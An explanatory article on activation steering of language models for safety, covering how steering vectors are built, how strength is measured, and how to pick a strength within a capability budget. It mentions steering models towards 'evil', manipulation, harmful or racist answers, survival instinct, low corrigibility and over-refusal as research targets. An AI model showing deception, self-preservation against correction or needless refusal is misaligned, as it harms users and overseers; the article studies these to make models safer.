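# How strongly a language model can be steered towards safer behaviour before its capabilities suffer

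## Steering, its strength, and what counts as a usable window

Activation steering changes how a large language model behaves while it runs, without retraining it or rewording the user's prompt. The operator adds a chosen vector (a long list of numbers) to the model's internal state as it produces text, which moves the text towards or away from some behaviour, such as refusal or flattery. Steering is attractive partly because the operator can adjust its strength. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* that a written instruction has no such adjustment.

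A strongly steered model gets worse at tasks unrelated to the behaviour being steered, and past some point it stops writing sensible text at all. Only experiments can show how strongly an operator can steer a model for safety before that happens, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as improvement and as damage.

### Where the vector goes

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token position, it holds a vector that passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and its values at a given layer and position are the model's activations. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) studies four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The oldest, Llama 2 7B Chat, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. A 100-token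 question therefore produces 3,200 vectors in that model, and an operator could alter any of them.

Self-attention, the part of each layer that moves information between token positions, lets later tokens use information from earlier ones. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) therefore reads the activation vector at the last token, where it carries information from everything before it.

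Steering relies on the hypothesis that models represent high-level concepts as directions in the space of their activations. If agreeing with the user corresponds to a direction, moving the activations along it should make the model more agreeable, and moving them the opposite way should make it less so.

### Finding a direction

The best-known recipe is contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, introduced. They start from two-option questions. One tells the model that its developers would like it to use more slang and asks whether it consents; answer A accepts the change and answer B rejects it. They run the model on the question with one answer letter attached, run it again with the other, and record the residual stream at the letter both times. Subtracting one record from the other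 and averaging over N such pairs gives the steering vector for that layer:

v = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻)

Here h⁺ is the activation with the answer that shows the behaviour and h⁻ the activation with the opposite answer. The two prompts in a pair differ only in the final letter, so subtraction cancels most of the effect of topic and wording, and averaging over hundreds of pairs reduces the remaining noise. Panickssery and colleagues then add v, multiplied by a steering coefficient α, at every position after the user's prompt. A positive α pushes the model towards the behaviour and a negative α pushes it away. For example, they added the sycophancy vector to Llama 2 7B Chat and asked about a plan to eat only dessert at all meals. The model's reply described the plan as a great idea at α = 2 and declined to recommend it at α = −2.

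Other steering vectors are variations on this subtraction. The refusal direction is the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests. A persona vector, which targets a character trait, starts from a plain description of the trait. One model writes pairs of system prompts that encourage or suppress the trait, and the target model answers under both. The vector is the difference between the average activations over the two sets of responses (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

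Researchers can also find directions without first choosing a behaviour, by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This second network learns to rebuild a model's activations from a very large dictionary of directions, called features, using only a few at a time. Researchers then name each feature based on the kinds of text on which it is active. The dictionary behind Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) holds millions of features from its model Claude 3 Sonnet. Turning up the feature that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge made the model talk about the bridge.

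SAE features need no labelled examples but a lot of computation, whereas a CAA vector takes less than five minutes on one graphics processor. For safety work, it probably matters more that a CAA vector comes from a contrast in the behaviour itself, while a feature is named for where it is active. Anthropic warns that there is no inherent reason for this to match what the feature does to the output when someone turns it up.

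### Adding, clamping and removing

Once there is a direction, there are three basic things to do with it. The simplest is to add a multiple of it:

h ← h + αv

This operation applies the same push to every input, so a response that already shows the behaviour is pushed as hard as one that does not. Most of the evidence on steering strength concerns this operation.

Clamping is a way to steer with SAE features. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, describe it as forcing the coefficient for a concept. The strength setting is the value c that the operator chooses for the feature. If the feature has direction d and current value f, clamping adds (c − f)d, which is large where the feature was inactive and small where it was already close to c.

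Removing a direction takes out whatever amount of it is present:

h ← h − (h·u)u

where u is the direction scaled to length 1. In this plain form there is no coefficient to choose. It is tempting to think of removal as adding with a negative α, but a fixed subtraction can overshoot zero and leave the activation pointing the opposite way, while removal stops at zero. Anthropic lists this operation, under the name projective steering, among the methods that its 2024 study did not try, and notes that it would also affect other features correlated with the one removed.

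### Four safety targets

Refusal means declining a request. Steering aims to make the model refuse more harmful requests, and the obvious risk is over-refusal, where it declines harmless ones too. Sycophancy means going along with a user's stated opinion or preference even when the sound answer contradicts it, so the operator steers the model away from it.

Social bias covers answers that rely on stereotypes about characteristics such as age, gender and disability. Anthropic tested how steering 29 features related to social bias and political ideology affected it. Persona traits are the most loosely defined targets. Work on persona vectors has covered "evil", hallucination (making things up) and sycophancy, while *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) covers 50 behaviours, from personality traits to impersonations of public figures.

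Researchers test whether a behaviour has changed either by giving the model two answers and measuring the probability it assigns to the one that shows the behaviour, or by letting it write freely and having a second model grade the result. Panickssery and colleagues did both, using OpenAI's GPT-4 to grade the open-ended answers from 1 to 10.

### What the tests measure

The damage side has its own set of tests, most of which long predate the steering work.

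| Test | Task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects | Share correct |
| ARC-Challenge | Multiple-choice science questions | Share correct |
| HellaSwag | Picking the plausible continuation of an event | Share correct |
| GSM8K | Mathematics word problems | Share of final answers correct |
| BBQ | Questions about people from different social groups | Bias score by category, and accuracy |
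| Perplexity | Predicting each next token of existing text, such as WikiText-2 | Lower is better |
| Judged coherence | Free writing, which a second model grades | A short scale, such as 0 to 2 |

Unlike the other benchmarks, BBQ (the Bias Benchmark for QA) measures a behaviour that steering is meant to change, in this case nine forms of social bias. Some of its questions give enough context to settle the answer. Others leave it open, and an unbiased model should not answer those with a stereotype. The bias score can be positive or negative, so Yang and colleagues measure bias by the score's distance from zero. BBQ also has a separate accuracy score, which can be used to check whether steering has damaged the model's capabilities.

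Perplexity is calculated from the probabilities a model gives to the tokens that actually follow in a real text. A perplexity of 10 means roughly that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Different models split text into tokens differently, so Raj compares each steered model only with its own unsteered version.

In Raj's set-up, MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag all test the model by comparing a few fixed options. A model could keep picking the right option while its longer answers deteriorate, and only tests that make it write, such as GSM8K or those graded by a coherence judge, would show this. Yang and colleagues have their judge score fluency and relevance separately, each from 0 to 2, which makes sense because a steered model can write fluently about the wrong subject. However, Panickssery and colleagues caution that GPT-4's scores can change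 with the wording of the grading prompt, and they checked a sample by hand.

### What happens as the strength rises

At low strengths, steering seems to have no effect. It shifts the probabilities of the next tokens slightly, but rarely enough to change what the model writes. The size of this range depends partly on the measure, because a score based on answer probabilities can change even when a reader would notice no difference in the text.

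In the next range, the behaviour responds to the coefficient. Lambert illustrates this with a model steered towards the trait "evil". At α = 0.5 its advice is slightly less ethical and still mostly helpful, at 1.5 it suggests manipulation and deception, and at 2.5 it produces extreme content with apparent enthusiasm. Steering for safety would use a negative α to move the model away from the trait. Side effects also occur in this range, and Yang and colleagues found that they generally grow along with the intended effect in two sizes of Google's open model Gemma 2.

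Steering beyond the usable window degrades the text. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that stronger steering of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct tends to bring out more of the target concept, but past a certain range fluency and instruction following drop noticeably. The combined score therefore peaks at moderate strength. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a similar loss of judged coherence under uniform steering on the newer and larger Qwen3.6-27B.

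Steering too strongly can weaken the intended behaviour as well as degrade the text. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* finds that the expression of a trait rises and then falls as the steering coefficient grows. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), answers to two-option questions drift towards fifty-fifty at very large magnitudes. An operator who sees too little effect may therefore have set the coefficient too low or too high, and increasing it helps only if it was too low.

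Models break down at different steering coefficients. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026), a study of sycophancy, found that Mistral 7B produced usable text at every tested coefficient between −2.5 and 2.5 but none at −6. Qwen 2.5 and Phi-3.5 Mini stayed stable over the whole tested range. Some of this difference may arise because the same coefficient can mean a larger push in one model than in another.

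### The usable window

A steering strength is usable if it changes the behaviour by at least the amount the operator needs and keeps the loss of capability within a limit set beforehand (the capability budget, ε). The usable window is the range of strengths that meet both conditions. In the simplest case, the first condition sets the window's lower edge and the second sets its upper edge. Requiring more behavioural change raises the lower edge, and allowing less capability loss lowers the upper edge. The window therefore depends on these two thresholds as well as on the model and the vector, and a reported window means little without both thresholds and the tests used to check them.

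Whether a steering setting is usable depends on the chosen thresholds, as the original CAA results on Llama 2 13B Chat show. Subtracting the sycophancy vector once (α = −1) lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.56. In a separate test, one layer further on, the same subtraction lowered the average probability of the correct MMLU answer from 0.63 to 0.58. Panickssery and colleagues describe the effect of their interventions on MMLU as not significant. An operator who tolerates a loss of three points would reject this setting, and one who tolerates five could accept it, unless they needed sycophancy to fall by ten points. The five-point loss is also large relative to the model's margin over chance, because the researchers had cut the MMLU questions to two options. Guessing would therefore score 0.50, only thirteen points below the unsteered model.

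Many papers use the term "sweet spot", which can mean something weaker than a usable window. Anthropic's sweet spot is the range of steering factors, from −5 to 5, within which MMLU accuracy held up reasonably well for all 29 features. This covers only the capability condition, so a feature with no influence on bias would still have such a range. Taimeskhanov and colleagues come closer with a theoretical definition based on a simplified model. Theirs is the range of α in which the model favours tokens of the target concept and its predictions have not yet collapsed onto a handful of tokens.

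The window may be empty. The effect may peak below the required level, in which case permitting more capability loss won't help, or the damage may pass the limit before the effect is large enough. Raj's experiments give an idea of how often the window is empty. He tried to steer four models on seven behaviours in both directions, for a total of 56 cases. His selection procedure fell back on α = 0, or no steering, if no other tested strength was both useful and within the permitted loss. With a permitted loss of one percentage point on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, it fell back on zero in 32 cases. With three points it did so in one case, and with five points in none.

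The count of 32 empty windows may be too high. Raj requires the pessimistic end of a confidence interval to clear the limit, which is hard when the limit is one point and the benchmarks have around 1,500 questions, and he tried no strength below 0.5. The count may also be too low for practical purposes, because Raj sets no minimum for the behavioural gain, and an operator who needs a substantial gain would find more of the windows empty.

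## Measuring strength, and why effects and costs grow at different rates

The coefficients in published steering work vary widely. Raj tried values between −2 and 2, *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* went as far as −6, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues plot results at 200. A coefficient only multiplies a vector, so its effect depends on the vector's length and on the activations the vector is added to. A coefficient of 200 in one paper is therefore not necessarily a hundred times as strong as a coefficient of 2 in another, and anyone reusing a coefficient has to convert it first.

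A converted strength measures only the size of the intervention, not how much it changes the model's behaviour or capabilities. Some theory suggests that, at small strengths, the gain in safer behaviour should grow roughly in proportion to the strength, and the loss in capabilities roughly in proportion to its square. If that is right, light steering makes behaviour safer with relatively little loss in capabilities. This is the main theoretical reason to expect a usable range of strengths.

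### Why a coefficient of 5 is not always the same strength

The length of a CAA vector varies with the behaviour and the layer, while SAE feature directions usually have length 1. A coefficient of 5 therefore adds a vector of length 5 when applied to an SAE direction of length 1, but a vector of length 15 when applied to a CAA vector of length 3.

The length of activations also varies by layer. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, their typical length grows roughly in proportion to the layer number, from about 15 at layer 15 to about 27 at layer 27. An added vector of length 5 is therefore about a third as long as a typical activation at layer 15, but less than a fifth as long at layer 27.

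Papers also differ in how many token positions and layers they add the vector to. Panickssery and colleagues add it at every position after the user's prompt, whereas Taimeskhanov and colleagues add it at every position in the prompt or, in some runs, only at the last token. In *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) steer about twenty layers at once for racial bias and about nine for harmfulness. Each of those layers receives activations already changed by steering at earlier layers, so the coefficient for a single layer understates the total steering.

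Clamping adds a different amount at each token, so it has no single added length to compare with a CAA coefficient. Anthropic's range of −5 to 5 for SAE features in Claude 3 Sonnet therefore can't be compared with Raj's range of −2 to 2 without more information.

### Converting between units

Wolf and colleagues scale every steering vector to length 1 before multiplying it, so their coefficient equals the length added at each layer. Raj takes the CAA vectors for all seven of his behaviours at a layer, computes their mean length m, and rescales each vector to that length. At any one layer, α = 1 then adds the same length for refusal as for sycophancy. Neither method allows for the length of the activations, so Raj also reports the relative strength:

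η = |α| m / r

Here r is the average length of the unsteered activations at that layer, so an η of 0.5 means the added vector is half as long as a typical activation.

Suppose a paper used α = 5 with a vector of length 1 at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where r is about 15. The added length is 5 × 1 = 5, and η = 5/15, or about 0.33. An operator wants the same relative strength from a CAA vector of length 3 (an invented figure) at the same layer. Rearranging the formula gives α = ηr/m = 0.33 × 15/3, or about 1.7. At layer 27, a vector of length 3 would need α = 3 for the same relative strength. Using α = 5 with the CAA vector at layer 15 would give η = 1, making the added vector as long as the activation itself.

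Equal η does not mean equal effect, though. Raj compared his CAA vectors with random directions of the same length. The CAA vectors changed the probability of the intended behaviour by 0.124 on average, while the random directions barely changed it. Depth also matters. With η held at 0.20, steering one behaviour changed the others by about 0.036 on average at a point 42% of the way through the model, and by between 0.006 and 0.016 at the six other depths he tried. η also does not account for the number of positions or layers that receive the push, so a reported strength should come with those details.

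For SAE features, researchers often express strength as a multiple of the highest activation observed for the feature. This is convenient because that maximum comes with the feature, but it doesn't account for r. If a feature's highest activation is low, even a high multiple of it may add only a short vector.

The remaining unit measures the push by its result. KL divergence compares the next-token probabilities before steering, p₀, with those after it, p_α:

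KL = Σ p₀ ln(p₀ / p_α)

The sum runs over all possible next tokens and is zero if steering changed nothing. If a model gave two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and steering makes them 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.04. If steering makes them 0.6 and 0.4, it is about 0.23. The probabilities change three times as much in the second case, but the divergence is about six times as large, so KL does not grow in proportion to the coefficient.

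KL does have the advantage of reflecting the combined effect of layer, position and vector length. Raj measures it on 48 prompts about behaviours other than the one he is steering, so it captures unintended disturbance. He then strengthens random directions until they disturb those prompts about as much as the CAA vector does. Even then, the random directions move the intended behaviour by no more than 0.014 on average in any of his four models. However, KL depends on the choice of prompts, and an operator can measure it only by running the steered model.

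### Half the typical activation length

One experiment steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct along an SAE feature for the Eiffel Tower at layer 15 to make the model bring up the tower whatever the user asked. The best strength was about half the typical activation length (η ≈ 0.5), or about twice the feature's highest observed activation of 4.77. The model hardly mentioned the tower at lower strengths and repeated the letter E at higher ones.

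Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge demonstration reportedly used 5 to 10 times the maximum activation of its feature. For the Eiffel Tower feature, the same multiples would give a coefficient between 24 and 48, or an η of roughly 1.6 to 3.2. Llama's output almost always turned to gibberish at coefficients above 20. A multiple that works for one feature in one model may therefore be far too strong for another.

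The best coefficient also varied between prompts, and no single setting worked for both a question about the model's identity and a request for business ideas. At 8, the model gave a good in-character answer when asked who it was, but its business ideas showed no obvious effect. At 11, its business ideas clearly mentioned the tower, but its answer about who it was became repetitive nonsense.

The result at η = 0.5 is useful mainly as a rough warning of where text from a model of this size may start to break down, and is not a suitable recommendation for safety work. The target was a topic that had to appear in every answer, which is a demanding goal. "Best" meant the highest combined score for mentioning the tower, following the instruction and writing fluently, with no limit on the loss in any of them. On 400 test prompts, judged fluency at that setting averaged only 0.78 out of 2. Someone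 steering against sycophancy may need a much smaller change and would probably reject that much damage. Raj's CAA results give the warning some support, since language modelling tends to worsen in them as η rises.

### What theory derives as the strength rises

Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive the response to α from a deliberately simple model of language. Each concept is a set of tokens, and no token belongs to two concepts. Each context contains tokens from one concept only, and a token is more likely after a context of its own concept than after any other. The language model stores one vector per context and uses a single matrix to turn that vector into next-token probabilities, with no attention or stacked layers. After training, these probabilities match the data perfectly. The steering vector is the usual difference of averages, computed from the stored vectors.

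Under these assumptions, everything depends on one number per token. M(z) is the average log-probability of token z after the contexts that show the concept, minus its average log-probability after the contexts that do not. It is positive for tokens of the target concept and negative for the rest. Steering multiplies each token's probability by an exponential factor and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

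p_α(z) = p(z) e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) e^(αM(z′))

An invented example shows the consequences. Two tokens, A and B, belong to the target concept and have M = 1 and M = 2. All other tokens are treated as a single token with M = −0.5. Cross-entropy is the average negative log probability that the model assigns to the actual next token, so a rise means worse prediction. Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy.

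| α | Token A | Token B | Other | Target concept in total | Rise in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.39 |
| −1 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 1.78 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 5.94 |

Although token A belongs to the concept, its probability rises and then falls as α increases, because token B overtakes it. The theory predicts this rise and fall for most tokens. The total probability of the target concept, however, never falls, and follows an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. At α = 4 the concept is almost certain to appear, but nearly all the probability is on one token.

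Most safety work steers a model away from a concept, which follows the same curve in the other direction. In the example, α = −1 cuts the concept from 0.15 to 0.03 and raises cross-entropy by 0.14. Moving to α = −2 cuts the concept by only about another 0.02 and brings the total rise in cross-entropy to 0.39. A model that seldom shows a bad trait is already near the flat end of the curve, where stronger steering mostly raises cross-entropy.

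For cross-entropy, the theory gives a rise of ½ Var(M) α² when α is close to zero, where Var(M) is the variance of M over the tokens the model would normally produce, averaged over contexts. The formula has no linear term because a perfectly trained model already predicts its data as well as possible, so a push in either direction makes it worse. The formula becomes less accurate as α moves away from zero. In the example, it gives 0.014 at α = 0.25, where the true rise is 0.016, but 0.23 at α = 1, where the true rise is 0.37.

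Taimeskhanov and colleagues' conclusion that steering necessarily harms overall performance depends on the assumption of perfect training. A real model doesn't answer MMLU questions as well as possible, so a little steering could in principle raise its score. Their measurements do support the general pattern. In all eleven models they tested, which had up to 8 billion parameters, cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text was lowest near α = 0 and rose as α moved away from zero in either direction.

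At large steering strengths, cross-entropy keeps rising in the simple model but levels off in a real transformer. A transformer rescales its final activation to a standard length before choosing a token. Once the added vector is far longer than the original activation, the rescaled activation is just the steering direction, and the output no longer depends on the prompt. A plateau in cross-entropy at high strength is therefore no sign of safety, because the model has stopped responding to the user.

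Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the S-shaped curve for the concept more often than not, but it held less reliably than the result for cross-entropy. The worst exceptions came when they steered early layers or tried harder concepts such as lying. At some strengths the most likely next token was a punctuation mark, and the output degenerated. Some of the deviation came from measurement error. For one model steered towards "evil", the judge had counted words like "cold" and "sad" as evil, and a more precise grading prompt removed most of the false early peak.

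The judge's usual test was also lenient, since any word linked to the concept passed. This helps explain why concept probability can keep rising here while *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* finds that trait expression eventually falls. A model steered hard towards sycophancy becomes more likely to produce tokens such as "brilliant" and "impeccable", but a string of compliments is no longer an answer that flatters someone's opinion.

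### Why small pushes may be cheap

Wolf and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different route, and they treat alignment and helpfulness separately. They score alignment as the probability of an acceptable answer minus the probability of an unacceptable one, which gives a number B between −1 and 1. If the push separates every acceptable answer from every unacceptable one in the final layer, then

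B(α) ≥ tanh(kα + artanh B₀)

where B₀ is the unsteered score and k is larger when the separation is cleaner. The tanh function is the S-shaped curve again, and near its middle it is almost a straight line. For a model that starts in that region, each small increase in α therefore buys about the same guaranteed improvement. A model that starts very close to −1 needs some steering before the line begins, and near 1 there is little left to gain.

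Helpfulness is the probability of a correct answer to a question unrelated to the steered behaviour. Wolf and colleagues assume that for such questions the push is random noise, which favours some wrong answers over the right one and disfavours others. If the push multiplies one wrong answer's weight by e^x and another's by e^(−x), the average factor is about 1 + x²/2, because the terms proportional to x cancel. Doubling x from 0.1 to 0.2 therefore raises the average gain in wrong answers' weight from about 0.5% to about 2%.

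The formal result is weaker than the slogan "linear gain, quadratic loss" suggests. It sets a ceiling on helpfulness:

P(α) ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀) a (1 + b²α²/2))

P₀ is the unsteered probability of a correct answer, b is the rate at which the noise grows, and a, which is at most 1, measures how tight the ceiling is. Wolf and colleagues found a to be 0.5 or less. With P₀ = 0.6, a = 0.5 and b = 0.5, the ceiling is 0.75 at α = 0 and doesn't drop below 0.6 until α reaches about 2.8. Up to that point, the theorem is compatible with no loss of helpfulness, but also with a severe loss, because a ceiling doesn't prevent helpfulness from falling. For questions with four options, the ceiling itself holds only with probability one half.

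The evidence for a quadratic loss therefore comes mainly from measurement. Wolf and colleagues steered Llama 2 13B, a model without safety training, towards harmless and non-racist answers, and its chat version towards harmful and racist ones. A coefficient of 2.5 was enough to turn the behaviour score from negative to positive in every case. The probability of correct answers on three MMLU subjects peaked at a coefficient near zero and fell along a roughly parabolic curve. Wolf and colleagues describe the loss at 2.5 as "not too great". The chat model's scores on a programming test had a similar peak. None of these main experiments tried to make a safety-trained model safer, which is what most operators would want.

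There are several places where the argument stops holding:

- The final activations shift in proportion to α only while α is small.
- If the push separates acceptable from unacceptable answers imperfectly, the guarantee on alignment applies only below a certain strength, and with some slack. Above it, a few unacceptable answers on the wrong side of the divide may gain too much weight.
- The loss can't stay quadratic, since accuracy on four-option questions levels off near the 25% expected from guessing.
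- A straight line for the average can hide abrupt changes in individual answers. When the model always picks its likeliest token, each harmful request flips from compliance to refusal at its own strength, and the average looks smooth only because those strengths are spread out.

The assumption of random noise seems to me the weakest part of the argument for safety work. It is reasonable when a racism vector is applied to a question on international law, but much less so when a refusal vector is applied to a question about drug doses, because that vector directly affects whether the model answers. The effects would then no longer cancel, and the loss would contain a term proportional to α, which is noticeable even at the smallest strengths.

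### A toy calculation

Suppose, using invented numbers, that steering at strength α raises the probability of the wanted behaviour by 0.10α and lowers benchmark accuracy by 0.01α². An operator needs a gain of at least 0.05 and can accept an accuracy loss of at most 0.03 (3 percentage points).

The gain requires 0.10α ≥ 0.05, so α must be at least 0.5. The budget requires 0.01α² ≤ 0.03, so α can be at most √3, or about 1.7. The usable window runs from 0.5 to about 1.7. If the operator needs a gain of 0.20 instead, α must be at least 2, where the loss is 4 points, so no value of α meets both requirements.

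If the gain is gα and the loss is cα², the largest gain for an allowed loss of ε is g√(ε/c). Here that is about 0.17. Doubling the allowed loss to 6 points raises the largest gain only to about 0.24, because it grows with the square root of ε. Doubling g with a cleaner steering vector helps more, because it doubles the largest gain.

The units don't affect the outcome. If the vector is half as long, every coefficient doubles and the window becomes 1 to about 3.5, but the largest gain is still 0.17. So two papers can report different windows for the same intervention.

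However, a direct effect on the tested capability greatly reduces the gain possible within the budget. If the loss is 0.02α + 0.01α², it reaches the budget at α = 1, and the largest gain drops to 0.10. If the loss is 0.06α + 0.01α², it is 3.25 points at α = 0.5, which exceeds the budget even for the modest gain of 0.05.

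## Choosing a strength under a capability budget

The toy calculation assumed that the operator knows how gain and loss grow with α. In practice, an operator has only noisy measurements at a few coefficients, and one of them may look best only by chance. Raj's selection procedure guards against this. He tests it on Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. The seven behaviours he steers are sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), survival instinct, myopic reward (preferring an immediate reward to a better later one) and coordination with other AI systems. Steering each behaviour in both directions in each model gives the 56 cases mentioned earlier.

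### Splitting the data and choosing a layer

Raj splits the questions for each behaviour into three sets. He builds the steering vector from one, uses another to choose the layer and coefficient, and keeps the last for a final test. The sets have 900, 300 and 300 questions for sycophancy, but only 204, 68 and 68 for corrigibility. He also divides MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag into a selection set and an unseen set, each with 1,172 to 1,500 questions.

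He chooses the layer by its effect on behaviour alone. The behaviour score is the average probability of the answer that shows the behaviour, counting only the two answers offered. He first steers at every layer with α = −1 and α = 1 and finds the layer where the score differs most between the two. He then tries nine values of α, from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5, at each of the nine layers centred on that one. For each layer, he adds the largest increase in the score to the largest decrease, and he keeps the layer with the highest total.

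The chosen layers form a narrow band in each model. They lie between 35% and 52% of the way through Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, but between 63% and 70% of the way through Qwen2.5. They also vary slightly by behaviour. In Llama 2, the procedure selects layer 11 for survival instinct, layer 12 for sycophancy and layer 13 for the other five. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) finds that the best layer depends on the concept, and warns that evaluations at one fixed layer can mislead. An operator who copies a layer from another model may conclude that a vector is weak when it would work well a few layers away.

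Ignoring capability at this stage saves a lot of benchmark runs, but the procedure would miss any neighbouring layer that gives nearly the same gain with a much smaller loss of capability. It also favours layers where steering can both increase and decrease sycophancy, whereas someone who only wants less sycophancy could rank layers by the decrease alone.

### Choosing the coefficient

With the layer fixed, Raj runs the three capability benchmarks at every coefficient, comparing the steered and unsteered models on the same questions. For each benchmark, he calculates the change in accuracy and a lower confidence bound on that change. The bound is a pessimistic estimate that allows for chance in which questions the benchmark contains. To calculate it, he randomly draws as many questions as the benchmark contains, allowing repeats, and works out the accuracy change on them. He does this 10,000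 times and takes the lower end of the middle 95% of the results.

A coefficient stays in the running if

min L_k(α) ≥ −ε

where L_k is the lower bound for benchmark k and the minimum is over the three benchmarks. From the coefficients that remain, Raj picks the one with the largest behavioural gain in the intended direction. Zero, or no steering, is always a candidate.

Here is an invented example of steering away from a behaviour. The accuracy columns show the worst of the three benchmarks, in percentage points.

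| α | Behavioural gain | Average accuracy change | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.04 | −0.3 | −1.1 |
| −1 | 0.09 | −0.9 | −1.9 |
| −1.5 | 0.13 | −2.1 | −3.4 |
| −2 | 0.12 | −4.4 | −6.0 |

With a budget of 1 point, the procedure selects no steering, even though the two weakest settings lose less than 1 point on average. It selects α = −1 with a budget of 3 points and α = −1.5 with a budget of 5. A rule based only on average loss would select α = −1 with a budget of 1 point and α = −1.5 with a budget of 3, but in both cases the true loss could plausibly exceed the budget.

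### How sample size alone can empty a one-point window

The gap between the average and the lower bound depends on how many answers flip under steering, from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If the numbers of flips in each direction are roughly equal, the standard error of the accuracy change is about √(d/n), where d is the share of answers that flip and n is the number of questions.

Suppose steering flips 4% of the answers on a 1,500-question benchmark, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. Accuracy hasn't changed, but the standard error of the change is √(0.04/1500), or about 0.5 points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so its lower bound is about −1.0 points, right at the limit of a 1-point budget.

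With randomly chosen questions, a harmless setting like this would pass each benchmark only about half the time. It has to pass all three, which would happen about one time in eight if chance affects each benchmark independently. With 6,000 questions per benchmark, the same setting would pass each one about 97% of the time. Raj acknowledges that his poor results at 1 point may partly reflect cautious bounds rather than real capability loss.

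Comparing the steered and unsteered models on the same questions makes the estimated drop in accuracy much more precise. For a model that scores about 60% on 1,500 questions, treating the two accuracies as separate measurements would give a margin of error of about 3.5 points on the difference, too wide to confirm that the drop is within even a 3-point budget.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating the smallest difference a benchmark can detect before deciding whether to run it. When the model writes its answers with some randomness, averaging several answers per question makes smaller differences detectable. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that comparing two typical models on the same 164 programming problems in HumanEval can detect a difference of about 8 points, or between 2 and 4 with averaging. Raj's benchmarks compare fixed options, so he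 would need more questions to detect smaller differences, because repeating the same ones would gain nothing.

### Freezing the setting and testing it on unseen data

Once the procedure has picked a layer and coefficient, Raj freezes them and tests them on the unseen questions. The setting passes if the lower bound on its behavioural gain is above zero and it again stays within the budget on all three capability benchmarks. If it fails, he doesn't choose another.

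| Budget | Cases that chose steering | Survived on unseen data | Share of those that chose steering | Share of all 56 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

With a 1-point budget, most of the failures come from the capability tests. Of the 24 settings, 23 keep a behavioural gain on unseen data, but only 9 stay within the budget. With a 3-point budget, 48 of 55 settings keep their gain, 44 stay within the budget, and 40 do both.

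The behavioural gains carry over very well to unseen data. The procedure selected 109 different settings across the three budgets. Their average gain was 0.125 on the selection data and 0.124 on the unseen data, and the rank correlation between the two was 0.945. The gain of a typical setting differed by only 0.019 between the two sets. Changes in capability are harder to confirm, probably because they are so small. An accuracy loss of one point is about as large as the margin of error, so a filter on capability tends to accept coefficients that scored well on the selection questions by chance.

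All 24 settings met the 1-point budget on the selection data, so a paper that stopped there could have reported 24 usable settings, 15 of which would have failed a repeat on unseen questions. The coefficients also had to stay frozen during that repeat. If Raj had picked new ones to suit the unseen questions, those questions would have become selection data too, and he would have needed a third set to check the result. A setting that failed may still meet the budget, but the unseen data can't rule out a larger capability loss.

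The results differ between models, but not consistently. At a 1-point budget, 4 of Mistral's 5 settings survive, but none of Llama 2's 3 do. At 3 points, Mistral has the lowest survival rate (8 of 14) and Qwen2.5 the highest (12 of 14). With so few cases, these results are weak evidence of which model is easiest to steer.

The pooled survival rates are only a rough guide for safety work. Half of the cases steer towards a behaviour and half away from it, so they include attempts to make a model more sycophantic or more prone to hallucination. The budget also covers only three benchmarks. GSM8K was not one of them, and the 3-point settings lowered average accuracy on it by about 10 points.

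### Other ways to choose

Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, choose the strength without considering capability. They pick the one that gives the most control over the behaviour on separate calibration data, fix it, and then check capability. A method that fails this check might pass at a lower strength, so failing is not evidence that the method has no usable strength. When several nearby strengths do about equally well, it is worth following their practice of choosing one from a stable stretch of the curve, because an isolated peak is more likely to be a fluke.

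In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) search over layers and coefficients together. They discard any combination that changes the model's next-token probabilities on harmless instructions by an average KL divergence of more than 0.1, then choose the remaining combination that performs best on validation data. This takes much less compute than running three benchmarks for every combination, and it can reject a layer where steering disturbs the model too much. However, a KL divergence of 0.1 doesn't correspond to any fixed loss of accuracy, so an operator could use KL to narrow the search but would still need benchmarks to check a budget in percentage points.

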